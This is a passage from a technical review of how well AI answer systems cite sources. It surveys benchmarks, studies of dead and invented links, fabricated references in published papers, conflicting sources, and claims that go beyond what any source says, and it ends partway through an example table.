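The benchmark *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) collects claims differently, which gives some idea of how much the parser's rule matters. It has 950 opening questions about legal cases, research papers, medical guidelines and coding. A second language model played the user and asked two follow-up questions to each, and every question included an instruction to cite sources.

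Outside coding, a program extracted only claims with a reference, so uncited sentences could not lower the score. It sampled up to five claims from each answer. A judge then searched for the cited source, read the relevant parts of the full text, including PDFs, and decided separately whether the reference was correct and whether the source supported the claim. A claim counted as hallucinated if it failed either test. In one case, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA but claimed that the question set covers "time-sensitive knowledge", when the paper requires questions whose answers do not change over time.

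The results for research questions show how much web search helped with each kind of failure:

| Model | Wrong references, no search | Wrong references, with search | Unsupported content, no search | Unsupported content, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 7.0% | 83.9% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1% | 6.4% | 73.8% | 51.6% |

Search made references much more reliable for both models, but it left a lot of unsupported content, most of which better references alone could not remove. With search, 29.6% of Opus's claims failed at least one of the two tests, and 7.0% had a wrong reference. If every wrong reference were replaced with a correct one that fully supported the claim, 22.6% of Opus's claims would still fail, as would 46.2% of GPT-5.2's.

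Some of the gap between the two models may come from what they cite. Fan and colleagues found that Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more often than GPT, which more often cited research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models could not open from the search results, so GPT may have described papers it had not fully read. A model can therefore improve its support score by choosing easier sources, which aren't always the ones a researcher wants.

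Averaged over the four subjects, search cut Opus's hallucination rate from 60.0% to 30.2% and GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. But Opus's rate rose slightly on coding, from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT-5.2's rose slightly on legal cases, from 33.5% to 35.6%. For coding, the benchmark counts whole answers that contain invented packages or functions.

In the three subjects with citations, hallucination rates rose in later turns of a conversation, partly because models repeated their own mistakes. Between 3% and 20% of the wrong references from the first answer came up again. If a system checks only each new answer and leaves earlier failed citations in the conversation, the model may reuse them.

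These rates are for deliberately difficult material. Half of the research questions came from papers with only 5 to 30 citations, and the questions covered subjects where detailed, little-known facts matter. By contrast, GPT-5 with reasoning and web search correctly answers 95.1% of SimpleQA's short factual questions. The judge also makes mistakes. On about 120 claims from research questions, it agreed with people 87.9% of the time about whether the citations supported the claim, while the two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

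Even so, the two benchmarks agree fairly well where they overlap. Onweller and colleagues found support for 76.8% of claims from Opus 4.5 and 58.8% from GPT-5.2, compared with 70.5% and 48.4% on Fan and colleagues' research questions. The questions and settings differ, so the agreement could be partly chance, but it suggests that the parser's treatment of uncited sentences isn't the main reason for the low scores. Both sets of figures describe models from late 2025 and early 2026 and may not hold for later ones.

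In medicine, VERICITE, presented at BioNLP 2026, measured citation support at only 27% to 41%. It used a DeBERTa checker, and if that checker was nearly as strict as the one Goo and colleagues tested on SciFact, true support could be much higher. In *HalluHard*, with search available, 70.8% of Opus 4.5's claims about medical guidelines passed, compared with 51.2% of GPT-5.2's.

### What a support check adds

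With this many unsupported claims, even a decent checker lets many through. If 30% of claims were unsupported before checking, AttrScore's keep and catch rates on SciFact would leave 18% of the passed claims unsupported, rising to 34% if half were unsupported before checking. These rates may differ for web research, so before-and-after tests of whole systems are more informative.

Qian, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCite*, built such a system, which has no connection with the medical study of almost the same name. It works in three stages:

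1. The model writes a draft with citations from five retrieved passages. An NLI model checks each statement against the passages it cites, and the system deletes the statements that fail.
2. The model considers each passage separately. If it judges a passage useful, it answers the question from that passage alone, and the NLI model checks those statements too.
3. The model combines the surviving statements into one answer, removes repetition and keeps the citations already in place.

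The team compared this with ordinary RAG on five small open models and four question sets. The table gives citation F1 over all four sets. It also gives a content score for the Reddit questions in ELI5, which is the share of claims in a reference answer that the response includes.

| Model | Citation F1, ordinary RAG | Citation F1, VeriCite | ELI5 content, ordinary RAG | ELI5 content, VeriCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
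| Llama 3 8B | 44.4 | 56.4 | 12.8 | 10.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 50.0 | 57.2 | 11.3 | 9.9 |
| GLM-4 9B | 43.8 | 49.7 | 14.4 | 12.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.2 | 59.0 | 14.0 | 12.1 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 47.2 | 57.6 | 15.7 | 13.7 |

Citations improved for every model, by 6 to 12 points. On ELI5, though, every model's content score fell by 12% to 17%. Explanations often need connecting statements that no single passage contains, and a filter of this kind will tend to delete them. On the other question sets, most of which ask for specific facts, results varied by model, and overall correctness hardly changed.

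Qian and colleagues tested what the check contributed by running the system without it, using Llama 3 8B on the general-knowledge questions in ASQA. Citation F1 fell from 77.7 to 68.9, slightly below the 69.5 of ordinary RAG, while the share of correct short answers was almost unchanged at 41.6%. On these questions, the check therefore accounted for the whole gain in citation quality but had no measurable effect on correctness. Better citations may not mean more accurate answers, at least when the original answers already came from mostly suitable passages.

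The result may be partly circular, because an NLI model computes the citation score and the system deletes whatever an NLI model rejects. The team reduced this concern by replacing the checker with DeepSeek-R1, a large language model. On 200 questions, citation F1 was 79.2 with DeepSeek-R1 and 80.1 with the NLI model, so the gain doesn't seem to depend on using similar models for checking and scoring. When Llama 3 8B checked its own statements, F1 was only 73.0. The system doesn't check the answer after the final rewriting stage, so the model could still introduce an unsupported statement there.

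Liu and colleagues noticed a related trade-off in 2023. Of the four search engines they tested, Bing Chat had the most accurate citations and the lowest usefulness ratings, while YouChat had the least accurate citations and the highest ratings. Bing Chat tended to copy closely from web pages, so its statements were easy to support but not always relevant. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, it copied statements about biological evolution. The usefulness ratings ranged only from 4.34 to 4.62 out of 5, and four systems are too few to establish a general rule. Still, a developer who rewards a system only for citation support could easily end up with answers that are supported but sometimes irrelevant.

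### Checking only whether the link works

A simpler check tests only whether the cited page exists. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that between 5% and 18% of links from ten commercial models and agents did not open. The researchers then searched for each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. A saved copy showed that the page had once existed. They counted links without one as invented, and these made up 3% to 13% of all links. They call this a lower bound, but it could be too high, because a real page that the archive never saved would also count as invented.

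None of the dead links from four OpenAI models with web search had an archived copy, which suggests that the models were composing addresses instead of copying them from search results. About two thirds of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once existed, so a fresher search index would help with those.

Rao and colleagues then gave three models a tool that tests links and let them correct their citations before finishing their answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gain depends on how well the model uses the tool. The smaller GPT-5 nano kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, for up to 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead.

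The real rates for the three larger models are probably a little higher than reported. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of their links, mostly because of paywalls, timeouts and sites that block automated visitors. When the team opened 600 of these in a real browser, 11% were dead. If that proportion holds for each model, another 1% to 2% of links don't work. The paper's breakdown also lists 2.4% of GPT-5.1's links as dead or probably invented, compared with 0.6% in the main result, perhaps because the breakdown includes links that the model later dropped.

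Answers may have lost some citations in the process. GPT-5.1 gave an average of 46.4 links per question in the team's large survey but 11.1 when it had the tool. Claude's average fell from 28.3 to 18.4, and Gemini's from 10.7 to 9.7. The survey and the correction test differed in set-up and number of questions, so the tool may not have caused the drop. Fewer links could be an improvement if the models dropped redundant ones, but nobody measured how many claims lost their only source.

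Results from Fan and colleagues and from Onweller and colleagues suggest that broken or wrong references are a fairly small part of the problem in systems that search the web. Working links are still useful, especially now that fabricated references have appeared in published papers.

### An audit of a legal system

In *L-MARS*, Yuan and Wang (2026) audited a legal question-answering system on 100 questions from past US bar exams, comparing better searching with link repair. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the answers and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged whether each cited source supported its claim.

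The simplest version of the system searched once and wrote an answer. A second version added a judge that decided whether the evidence was sufficient before the system wrote its answer. If it wasn't, the system searched again, up to three searches in total. A third version did most of its searching after the first draft. It checked each claim against its source and tried to replace links it could not reach. The table shows the results for the claims.

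| Version | Supported | Partly supported | Cited but unsupported | Unreachable link | No citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One search | 10.9% | 2.2% | 51.4% | 1.2% | 34.3% |
| Judge of evidence | 23.7% | 6.4% | 54.1% | 2.4% | 13.2% |
| Link repair after the draft | 23.4% | 2.6% | 36.5% | 0.9% | 36.6% |

The judge more than doubled the share of supported claims and raised citation F1 from 0.131 to 0.254, a difference well outside the margin of error. It did this mainly by adding sources to claims that would otherwise have had none. The share of claims with a citation that didn't support them also rose slightly.

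Link repair reduced unreachable links, which were already rare, but its F1 of 0.287 was not a statistically significant improvement. The share of claims without a citation nearly tripled, from 13.2% to 36.6%. Yuan and Wang explain that the system drops a citation when it can't find a replacement. That can't account for the whole increase if the repair step acted only on links like those in the table, because the version with the judge had just 15 unreachable links, and the number of uncited claims rose by 129. The timing of the searches may matter more. A system that searches mostly after drafting has less to cite while writing, and its rate of uncited claims is close to that of the version with one search.

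Neither change clearly affected whether the system chose the right answer. Accuracy was 71% with one search, 76% with the judge, 69% with link repair and 74% with no search, and the margins of error overlap. Bar exam questions mostly require applying a legal rule to an invented dispute, so web pages rarely contain the answer.

On 50 questions about recent law, where the answer depends on finding a current source, the single-search version had a citation F1 of 0.747. The judge version scored 0.722 and the link-repair version 0.767, with no clear difference between them. GPT-5.4-mini with its built-in web search got 90% of these questions right, the same as the single-search version, but its citation F1 was only 0.223 because most of its citations pointed to pages that did not support the claims.

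The individual labels in this audit are not very reliable. A person judged 65 of the claims without seeing the program's verdicts, and agreed with those verdicts less than the team had required in advance. Much of the disagreement was over whether a link could be reached, which can change from day to day, but agreement on the other 35 claims was also slightly below the required level (a kappa of 0.52, against a target of 0.55). Yuan and Wang therefore ask readers to rely only on the comparisons between versions.

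That caution also applies to their comparison with commercial legal tools. They note that their rates of unreachable links, 1.2% and 2.4%, are well below the 17% to 33% that Magesh and colleagues reported. But Magesh and colleagues counted answers with false statements or false claims of support, not dead links. The closer equivalent is the share of claims whose source failed to support them, which was above 50% in both of those versions.

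## When the sources themselves are wrong

Even a perfect checker passes on a source's errors. For example, Retraction Watch's news article *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues found 4,406 invented references in an audit of medical papers. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) and other reports of the audit give the correct figure, 4,046, so someone probably swapped two digits. An AI answer that gave the figure as 4,406 and cited Retraction Watch would be fully supported by its source but still wrong.

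Errors like this make up f_s, the share of supported claims that are false. That share varies so much with the documents and questions that a single figure would mean little. The errors also have different causes, and a remedy for one cause often doesn't help with another.

### How a source can mislead

A misprint is an honest mistake, and usually an easy one to find, because other reports of the same event have the right number.

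An outdated document was correct when it was written. An article published two days after an earthquake gives a lower death toll than later articles do, and a checker will accept the old figure for as long as the page is online. Adding the date to the claim would fix this, if the passage includes the date.

Retracted papers are harder to deal with because copies often stay in circulation with no warning attached. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open-weight models whether 161 well-known retracted articles had been retracted. Given the titles and abstracts but no internet access, the models wrongly answered no in 82% to 88% of cases. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reason for it. They wrongly identified only 28 of 34,070 ordinary articles as retracted. Developers should look up a paper's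 status in a database rather than rely on the model.

Satire and opinion cause trouble because a program that cuts a passage out of a page can leave behind the context that shows how to read it. A few lines from a comedy show's transcript may contain no sign that they are jokes.

People can also plant false material. A support check doesn't protect against this, because the planted document does contain the claim. Planted errors will tend to concentrate on questions where somebody gains from a wrong answer, while ordinary errors are scattered over many subjects, so an error rate measured on ordinary documents is a poor guide to the risk.

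Finally, sources can contradict each other. CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find* reports Topaz as saying that nobody had corrected or retracted any of the errors his team found. But a statement from a co-author's employer, the University of Eastern Finland's *International AI-assisted audit finds fabricated references in nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical articles*, says that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, which means they had acted on about 45. The two accounts may be compatible, since a publisher can attach a warning to a paper without correcting it. Either way, a checker would pass both claims, because each matches its own citation. To detect the conflict, a system has to compare each claim with all the retrieved passages, including uncited ones.

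### News assistants and their sources

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) is a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025. Each broadcaster asked the assistants to use its own material where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 responses in 14 languages.

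At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of responses. Sourcing problems were the most common (31% of responses), followed by problems with accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its responses, compared with 15% to 24% for the other three assistants.

These figures don't measure how often the sources were wrong. The sourcing category covers missing citations, incorrect attributions and claims that the cited page doesn't support, and a support check could catch many of these problems. The accuracy category combines invented details with outdated information (EBU, 2025).

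Journalists found significant problems other than sourcing in 47% of answers about the number of deaths in the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9% of answers about how many countries will host the 2026 football World Cup. Outdated pages would produce this pattern, because a death toll changes from day to day and the number of hosts doesn't. Other questions had high rates for different reasons. The rate was 40% for whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, a question that requires an assistant to separate facts from opinions.

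In one case, Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini's answer began "According to sources from radiofrance.fr" and presented jokes from a satirical radio segment as evidence. The link went to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of this, so a checker would have caught the bad citation. If Gemini had linked to the segment's transcript, a checker could easily have passed most of the answer.

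The broadcasters judged answers about their own work, and they compete with the assistants for readers, so they may have been strict. The assistants were also improving. On the BBC's own questions, the share of answers with a significant problem fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%.

### How models choose between conflicting sources

When retrieved documents disagree, the generator has to pick one, report both or decline to answer. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models choose. They used invented people, places and organisations so that the models couldn't know the answers from training. They showed the models 7,440 pairs of tables, each pair in both orders. The two tables differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth, and the model was asked which value was right.

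The team first gave the tables without sources and then attributed them to two invented sources of different types, such as a government agency and a social media user. They measured the change in the probability of answer A, the value in table A:

$$\text{preference} = P(A \mid \text{sources named}) - P(A \mid \text{no sources named})$$

If a model gave A a probability of 0.50 at first and 0.70 once A was attributed to a government agency, the preference would be 0.20.

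The models ranked government sources first, newspapers second, and individuals and social media users last. Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government sources and newspapers to either individuals or social media users. They also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers. This order is reasonable for a date of birth in a civil registry, but less so for a dispute about a government's own conduct.

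However, repeating the information from the less credible source could reverse the preference for the more credible one. Extra training reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79.2% while keeping at least 72.5% of the original preferences. Without such training, a model can give a rumour more weight because several pages repeat it.

The models had no evidence of which table was right, so declining to choose would often have been the best answer. In a separate test, Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered". Qwen2.5 32B gave it an average probability of 59.4% when no sources were named, but Llama 3.1 8B gave it only 1.5%. Naming the sources lowered Qwen's figure to 45.8%. Multiple-choice questions about invented people differ greatly from ordinary use, and larger commercial models may do better.

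*ConflictScore* (2026) includes a method that makes the conflict explicit. If some of the documents contradict the main claim in an answer, a prompt returns the claim to the model with details of the conflict and instructions to re-examine the documents, considering their quality, date and credibility. This prevents the model from overlooking the conflict, but the model must still decide which source is credible, and repetition could mislead it there too.

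### Invented references in published papers

Language models also add errors to the documents that later systems retrieve. In the largest study of this, *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, where most papers have not been peer reviewed, and from PubMed Central, an archive of medical and biological journal articles.

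They searched for each reference's title in two large databases, used a language model to remove items that weren't academic works, and looked for the remaining titles in Google Scholar. Some titles had no match even before ChatGPT came out, because of typing errors or obscure journals. So the team didn't try to decide which individual references were invented. They estimated how far the share of unmatched references had risen above its level in November 2022, and multiplied that rise by the number of references:

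$$N_t = R_t \times \epsilon_t$$

Here R is the number of references in month t, ε is the rise in the unmatched share, and N is the estimated number of invented references. By August 2025 the rise was 0.27 percentage points in PubMed Central, or about 8,140 references that month. It was 0.39 points on arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv and 1.91 on SSRN. The estimate for all four collections in 2025 is 146,932 invented references.

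Zhao and colleagues call this estimate conservative, partly because they accepted inexact titles and counted a title as real if at least three records in Google Scholar mentioned it. But the total includes a projection for the last months of the year, and anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would raise it. To test the method, people searched by hand for 100 unmatched references from each collection, and the results broadly agreed with the estimates.

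Many fake references get past moderators, reviewers and editors. About 78.8% of the non-existent references in papers submitted to arXiv passed its moderation, and 85.3% of those in a set of bioRxiv papers remained in the versions that journals published. In a survey reported in *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 76.7% of reviewers did not check references thoroughly. Topaz told CBS News that an AI tool had inserted a fake reference into one of his papers, and that the reference passed several layers of review before an editor noticed it. Once such a paper comes out, Google Scholar may list the fake reference as a separate entry, which makes it look real to anyone who searches for it.

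A support check doesn't examine the references that a cited source relies on. Suppose an AI answer cites a real review article for a statement about a treatment, and the article's only evidence for the statement is a study that doesn't exist. A checker would correctly pass the statement. The statement may still be true, so the number of invented references is not an estimate of f_s. That number also leaves out real references that don't support the claims attached to them, which Zhao and colleagues consider more common and harder to detect.

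### Why the two audits disagree

In their audit, published in *The Lancet* in May 2026, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 invented references in papers published over more than three years. Zhao and colleagues estimate that PubMed Central had about twice as many in a single month.

| | Zhao and colleagues | Topaz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | Four collections | Open-access papers in PubMed Central |
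| Period | January 2020 to August 2025, then a projection to December | January 2023 to February 2026 |
| References included | Those with a title | Those with a PubMed identifier |
| Method | Estimate the rise in unmatched titles | Count references found in none of four databases |
| Result | 146,932 in 2025 | 4,046 in the whole period |

The number of collections explains only part of the difference. The PubMed Central papers that Zhao's team sampled had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% is roughly 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. That is about 27 times the 51.3 per 10,000 papers that Topaz's team found at the end of 2025.

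The main reason is probably that the Topaz audit left out references without a PubMed identifier, which were 23% of the total, according to HealthDay. PubMed gives these numbers only to papers in its index, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if a person or a program had attached another paper's number to it. Most invented references are therefore likely to be in the group that was left out. If nearly all of them were, about 1.2% of that group would have to be invented to produce the higher rate. That is plausible, since the rate on SSRN is higher still.

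The Topaz team also filtered out doubtful cases to avoid false accusations. They estimated that 91% of the references they flagged were invented. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) notes that they did not estimate how many they missed. Their count, or about 3,700 after allowing for false alarms, is best treated as a minimum.

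The audits agree much better about the trend, with both finding a steep rise in invented references from the middle of 2024. In the Topaz audit, one paper in 2,828 had an invented reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Rao and colleagues describe a similar rise at three computational linguistics conferences, from 0.28% of papers in 2024 to 2.59% in 2025. Language models are the most likely cause, although Topaz's team also mentions companies that sell fraudulent papers and changes in which journals PubMed Central includes.

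### When agreement between sources helps

Requiring a second source can guard against a wrong one, but how much it helps depends on whether the sources' errors are independent. Suppose two sources each give the wrong answer to a yes/no question 10% of the time. Both are wrong 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time if their errors are independent, but 10% of the time if one copies the other.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Let c be the probability that the second source copied the first, and assume that it otherwise worked independently. Then

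$$\Pr[\text{both wrong}] = 0.10c + 0.01(1-c)$$

In this example, two independent sources are both right 81% of the time and both wrong 1% of the time, so they agree 82% of the time. When they agree, the chance that they are wrong is therefore 1/82, or about 1.2%.

| Chance that one copied the other | Both wrong | Wrong when they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 25% | 3.3% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.5% | 6.0% |
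| 100% | 10.0% | 10.0% |

Even a one-in-four chance of copying roughly triples the risk.

The coverage of the Topaz audit shows why it matters whether sources that agree got their information from the same place. CIDRAP, HealthDay and Practical Neurology all give the number of invented references as 4,046. Their agreement is strong evidence that Retraction Watch misprinted the number, because separate writers are unlikely to make the same typing error. But their agreement is not evidence that the audit found all the invented references, because all three outlets took the number from the same letter in *The Lancet*.

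Copying is common in research as well. Aaron Tay, who heads data services at Singapore Management University's library, warns that later papers can summarise and cite one unreliable paper until its claim looks like the field's consensus. An AI answer could then cite three of these later papers, and a checker would correctly pass all three citations. A system that uses the number of citations to measure confidence should trace each claim to its origin and count each origin once. This will often be difficult because writers don't always credit the source they copied.

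### Vetted collections, reliability scores and "according to"

One response is to let the system search only a closed collection that people have vetted. This is the strongest defence against satire and planted material, since an outsider can't easily add a document. Vetting also seems to reduce errors. The estimated rate of invented references in PubMed Central is about a seventh of the rate on SSRN, although the subjects differ. Papers that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of those they accepted.

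A closed collection of documents is only as reliable as its vetting, and peer review alone is weak vetting for this purpose. Zhao and colleagues found noticeably fewer invented references in the journals with the highest scientific impact, but no clear relation between impact and the rate of invented references across the broad middle range. Someone also has to keep removing retracted and outdated documents. The generator can still misread sources in a closed collection, as the errors of legal research tools show. Such a collection suits a hospital that wants answers from its current guidelines better than a public assistant that has to answer questions about anything.

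Another approach is to score sources for reliability and prefer the better ones. This can lower the average error rate, but the score applies to the whole source, not to a particular claim. Radio France would score well as a broadcaster, and its comedy segment would share that score. Retraction Watch misprinted a number even though it specialises in errors in research.

Using a language model to score sources adds further problems. Schuster and colleagues asked their models directly which of two sources was more credible and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. In 38 of 195 comparisons, the stated preference was the opposite of the one the model had acted on. Scores based on outside records, such as a list of retractions, should be more dependable. Topaz's team recommends that indexing services attach warnings to the records of affected papers. Retrieval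 systems could then read those warnings, though a warning can appear only after someone has found the problem.

The remaining option is to attribute the claim to its source within the sentence. "According to Retraction Watch, the audit found 4,406 invented references" is true, even though the claim it attributes to Retraction Watch is false. If the checker is right about what the source contains, every sentence of this form is true, and f_s falls to zero for those sentences because the claim has changed. The user, who asked about the audit, gets a fact about Retraction Watch and still has to decide whether to believe what it reported.

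That can be a fair division of work if the reader knows the source or can look into it, but many readers won't. In BBC research quoted by the EBU and BBC, just over a third of UK adults said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. People who trust AI this much may take a familiar name as confirmation.

The attribution also has to describe the source properly. Gemini's answer about Musk named Radio France, but the broadcaster's evaluator objected that it didn't say the material was humorous. "According to a comedy segment on Radio France" would have given readers a reason for doubt. The same answer credited another claim to a Wikipedia page without linking to it. That page attributed the claim to "some media outlets" and referred to a paywalled *Le Monde* article, so readers would have had to pay to check the original source.

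Attribution is most useful when the system finds a conflict between sources and reports both sides. A reader who sees "CIDRAP gives 4,046 and Retraction Watch gives 4,406" can't tell which figure is right, but knows that at least one is wrong and that the original letter is worth checking.

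## Claims that go beyond what any source says

The argument for checked citations depends on useful answers being made up of claims that passages support, but many questions have no such answer. Someone who asks whether a drug works in older people, or which of two treatments is better, may want a synthesis claim, which is a conclusion that combines, generalises or weighs several passages but that no document states.

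Most checkers test only sentences with a citation, so they often skip synthesis claims. *DEER* (2025), a benchmark for expert research reports, also traces uncited sentences back to sources cited elsewhere in the report. But it compares only three of its six types of claim with outside evidence. The other three cover claims that are structural, internal to the report or otherwise unverifiable, and a report's own conclusions could easily fall into one of these types.

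### Five kinds of synthesis claim

The examples in the table are invented. The last column assumes a checker that makes no mistakes and has every relevant passage.

| Kind | Example | Could the checker decide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction from two passages | One passage says the trial took place at St Anne's Hospital and another says the hospital is in Leeds, so the trial took place in Leeds. | Yes, if it reads the passages together |
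| Calculation | Blood pressure fell by 6 mmHg with the drug and 2 mmHg with a placebo, a difference of 4 mmHg. | Yes, if the two figures are comparable |
| Generalisation to a new group | The drug lowered blood pressure in younger adults, so it does the same in people over 65. | It can decide that the claim doesn't follow, but not whether it is a reasonable inference |
| Comparison or judgment of weight | The drug is a better choice than an older one because it causes fewer side effects. | It can decide the facts, but not how much they matter |
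| Statement that no evidence exists | No study has tested the drug in people over 65. | Only for the documents it has |

A conclusion deduced from two passages meets the definition of support, because anyone who accepts both passages must accept the conclusion. ALCE's joint test covers such cases, but in *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024), checkers usually did worse when they had to combine passages. They also accepted many partly supported claims, often because the claim and the passage shared keywords. Checkers also commonly reject supported claims. In tests by Li and colleagues, 39% of GPT-3.5's wrong rejections came from failing to draw a necessary inference or summarise the evidence.

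Ordinary software can do a calculation once it has the right numbers, but knowing what the numbers mean is harder. If one drug lowered blood pressure by 6 mmHg and another by 4 mmHg in a separate trial, the difference is 2 mmHg, but the first drug may not work better, because the trials may have enrolled different kinds of patients. To guard against this mistake, the checking instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for research reports, require the checker to preserve conditions, dates and denominators. The checker may combine several passages to support a claim but may not fill in a missing premise.

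### Whether several passages are enough

A checker that scores passages one at a time needs a rule for combining the scores. If it takes the highest score, it can accept a claim when one passage looks supportive but a necessary fact is missing. If it takes the average, several irrelevant passages can hide one that contradicts the claim. Qiu, Han and Huang (2026), in *SURE-RAG*, therefore treat sufficiency as a property of the whole set of passages. Their system has three steps:

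1. A DeBERTa model compares the answer with each passage and gives probabilities for support, refutation and neither.
2. A program summarises these probabilities in a few figures, such as the strongest support, the strongest refutation and the disagreement between passages.
3. A simple statistical classifier uses the figures to label the evidence as supporting the answer, refuting it or insufficient. The system answers only if the label is "supported" and a confidence score is high enough.

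The team built 4,026 test examples from HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one fact. In some examples they removed a necessary fact or substituted a passage on the same topic. In others they kept the evidence and changed the answer. The table gives macro-F1 for the three labels.

| Method | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Highest passage score | 0.59 |
| Word overlap alone | 0.61 |
| Average passage score | 0.65 |
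| GPT-4o (on 438 of the examples) | 0.73 |
| One DeBERTa model reading all the passages together | 0.89 |
| SURE-RAG, after calibration | 0.91 |

Considering the passages as a set clearly helped, but a model that read them all together did almost as well as SURE-RAG. SURE-RAG scores each passage separately, and its classifier receives only summaries of those scores. It may therefore have learned roughly how many supportive passages a complete set contains, which would not show whether the facts in them connect.

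When SURE-RAG answered only the 30% of questions it was most confident about, 16.4% of its answers lacked sufficient evidence, compared with 25.9% for the averaging method. At 70%, the figures were 54.6% and 53.5%. The second comparison means little, because the results imply that only about a third of the examples had sufficient evidence. Even if a perfect system had answered 70% of the questions, more than half of its answers would have lacked sufficient evidence.

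SURE-RAG did much worse on HaluBench, a test with longer and more natural answers. Its F1 for recognising bad answers was 0.33, against 0.74 for GPT-4o. Qiu and colleagues conclude that judging sufficiency in a controlled test and detecting ordinary hallucinations are different problems, so a developer can't assume that a system good at one will be good at the other.

A checker that reads only cited passages also depends on the generator to cite every passage the checker needs. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, breaks source documents into small claims tied to exact quotations, groups equivalent claims and writes the summary from them. On a set of news articles, this method raised recall for claims with several sources from 38% to 64%.

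### From the trial to people over 65

Both passages in the blood-pressure example are accurate, but "it works in people over 65" follows from neither. Passage A gives only an average for 412 adults with a mean age of 48, and passage B covers only dizziness.

Both passages could be true and the claim still false. Suppose 40 participants were over 65 and the drug did nothing for them, but it lowered the other 372 participants' blood pressure by about 6.6 mmHg. The average for the whole trial would still be 6 mmHg. Older patients could also have had more dizziness for some unrelated reason.

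Reading the passages together doesn't show that the drug works in older patients. A model might infer this from passage B because low blood pressure can cause dizziness, but that inference assumes the drug caused the dizziness by lowering blood pressure, which neither passage states.

The correct label is therefore "insufficient", but that label covers claims of very different quality. Passage A doesn't entail that the drug works in 50-year-olds or that it works in newborn babies, so an entailment test gives both claims the same label. A doctor would probably accept the first claim and reject the second, knowing how age changes the body's response to drugs.

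Language models often broaden findings without being asked. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes:

- replacing a result about particular participants with a general statement, such as "parental warmth is protective"
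- moving a past-tense result into the present tense
- turning a finding into a recommendation

Such broad statements appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and in 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the researchers told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number of summaries containing them rose to 80. Claude models broadened findings least. In a separate comparison using full articles, the odds of a broad statement were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in summaries written by experts.

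These counts measure how often the models went beyond the text, which isn't always an error. A change of tense can be harmless, and Peters and Chin-Yee call generalisation an essential part of science when the evidence warrants it. The models also date from March 2025 or earlier. Even so, the result for the accuracy prompt suggests that developers can't rely on a simple instruction to prevent overgeneralisation.

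### Weighing evidence and reporting that there is none

Comparisons also involve value judgments. Suppose a new drug lowers blood pressure by 6 mmHg and makes 10% of patients dizzy, while an old one lowers it by 4 mmHg and makes 3% dizzy. A checker can confirm all four figures, but whether the extra 2 mmHg is worth the extra dizziness depends on the patient, and the answer may differ for someone likely to be injured in a fall.

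When sources conflict, answering requires judging how much weight each one deserves. *DRNOISE* (2026) found that a single plausible but misleading document could cause deep research agents to fail. Some failed even after retrieving decisive evidence against it, so better searching alone wouldn't have fixed the problem.

An AI can seldom cite a passage to support a claim that no evidence exists, unless someone has already reviewed the subject and reported finding none. A checker can confirm that none of 50 retrieved documents describes a trial in people over 65, but a document that wasn't retrieved might describe one. The narrower claim that none of the retrieved documents describes such a trial can be checked.

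Systems can also mistake missing evidence for evidence against a claim. One prompt in *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) also counts a claim as refuted when a thorough reading of the retrieved passages finds nothing to substantiate it. Under that definition, passages A and B would refute the claim about people over 65, although it could well be true.

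### What a fully supported answer can leave out

Every sentence in an answer can pass the check while the answer as a whole misleads. Suppose five studies have tested the drug in people over 65, and a system cites only two:

| Study | Participants | Average change in blood pressure | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Fell by 7 mmHg | Yes |
| 2 | 90 | Fell by 6 mmHg | Yes |
| 3 | 350 | None | No |
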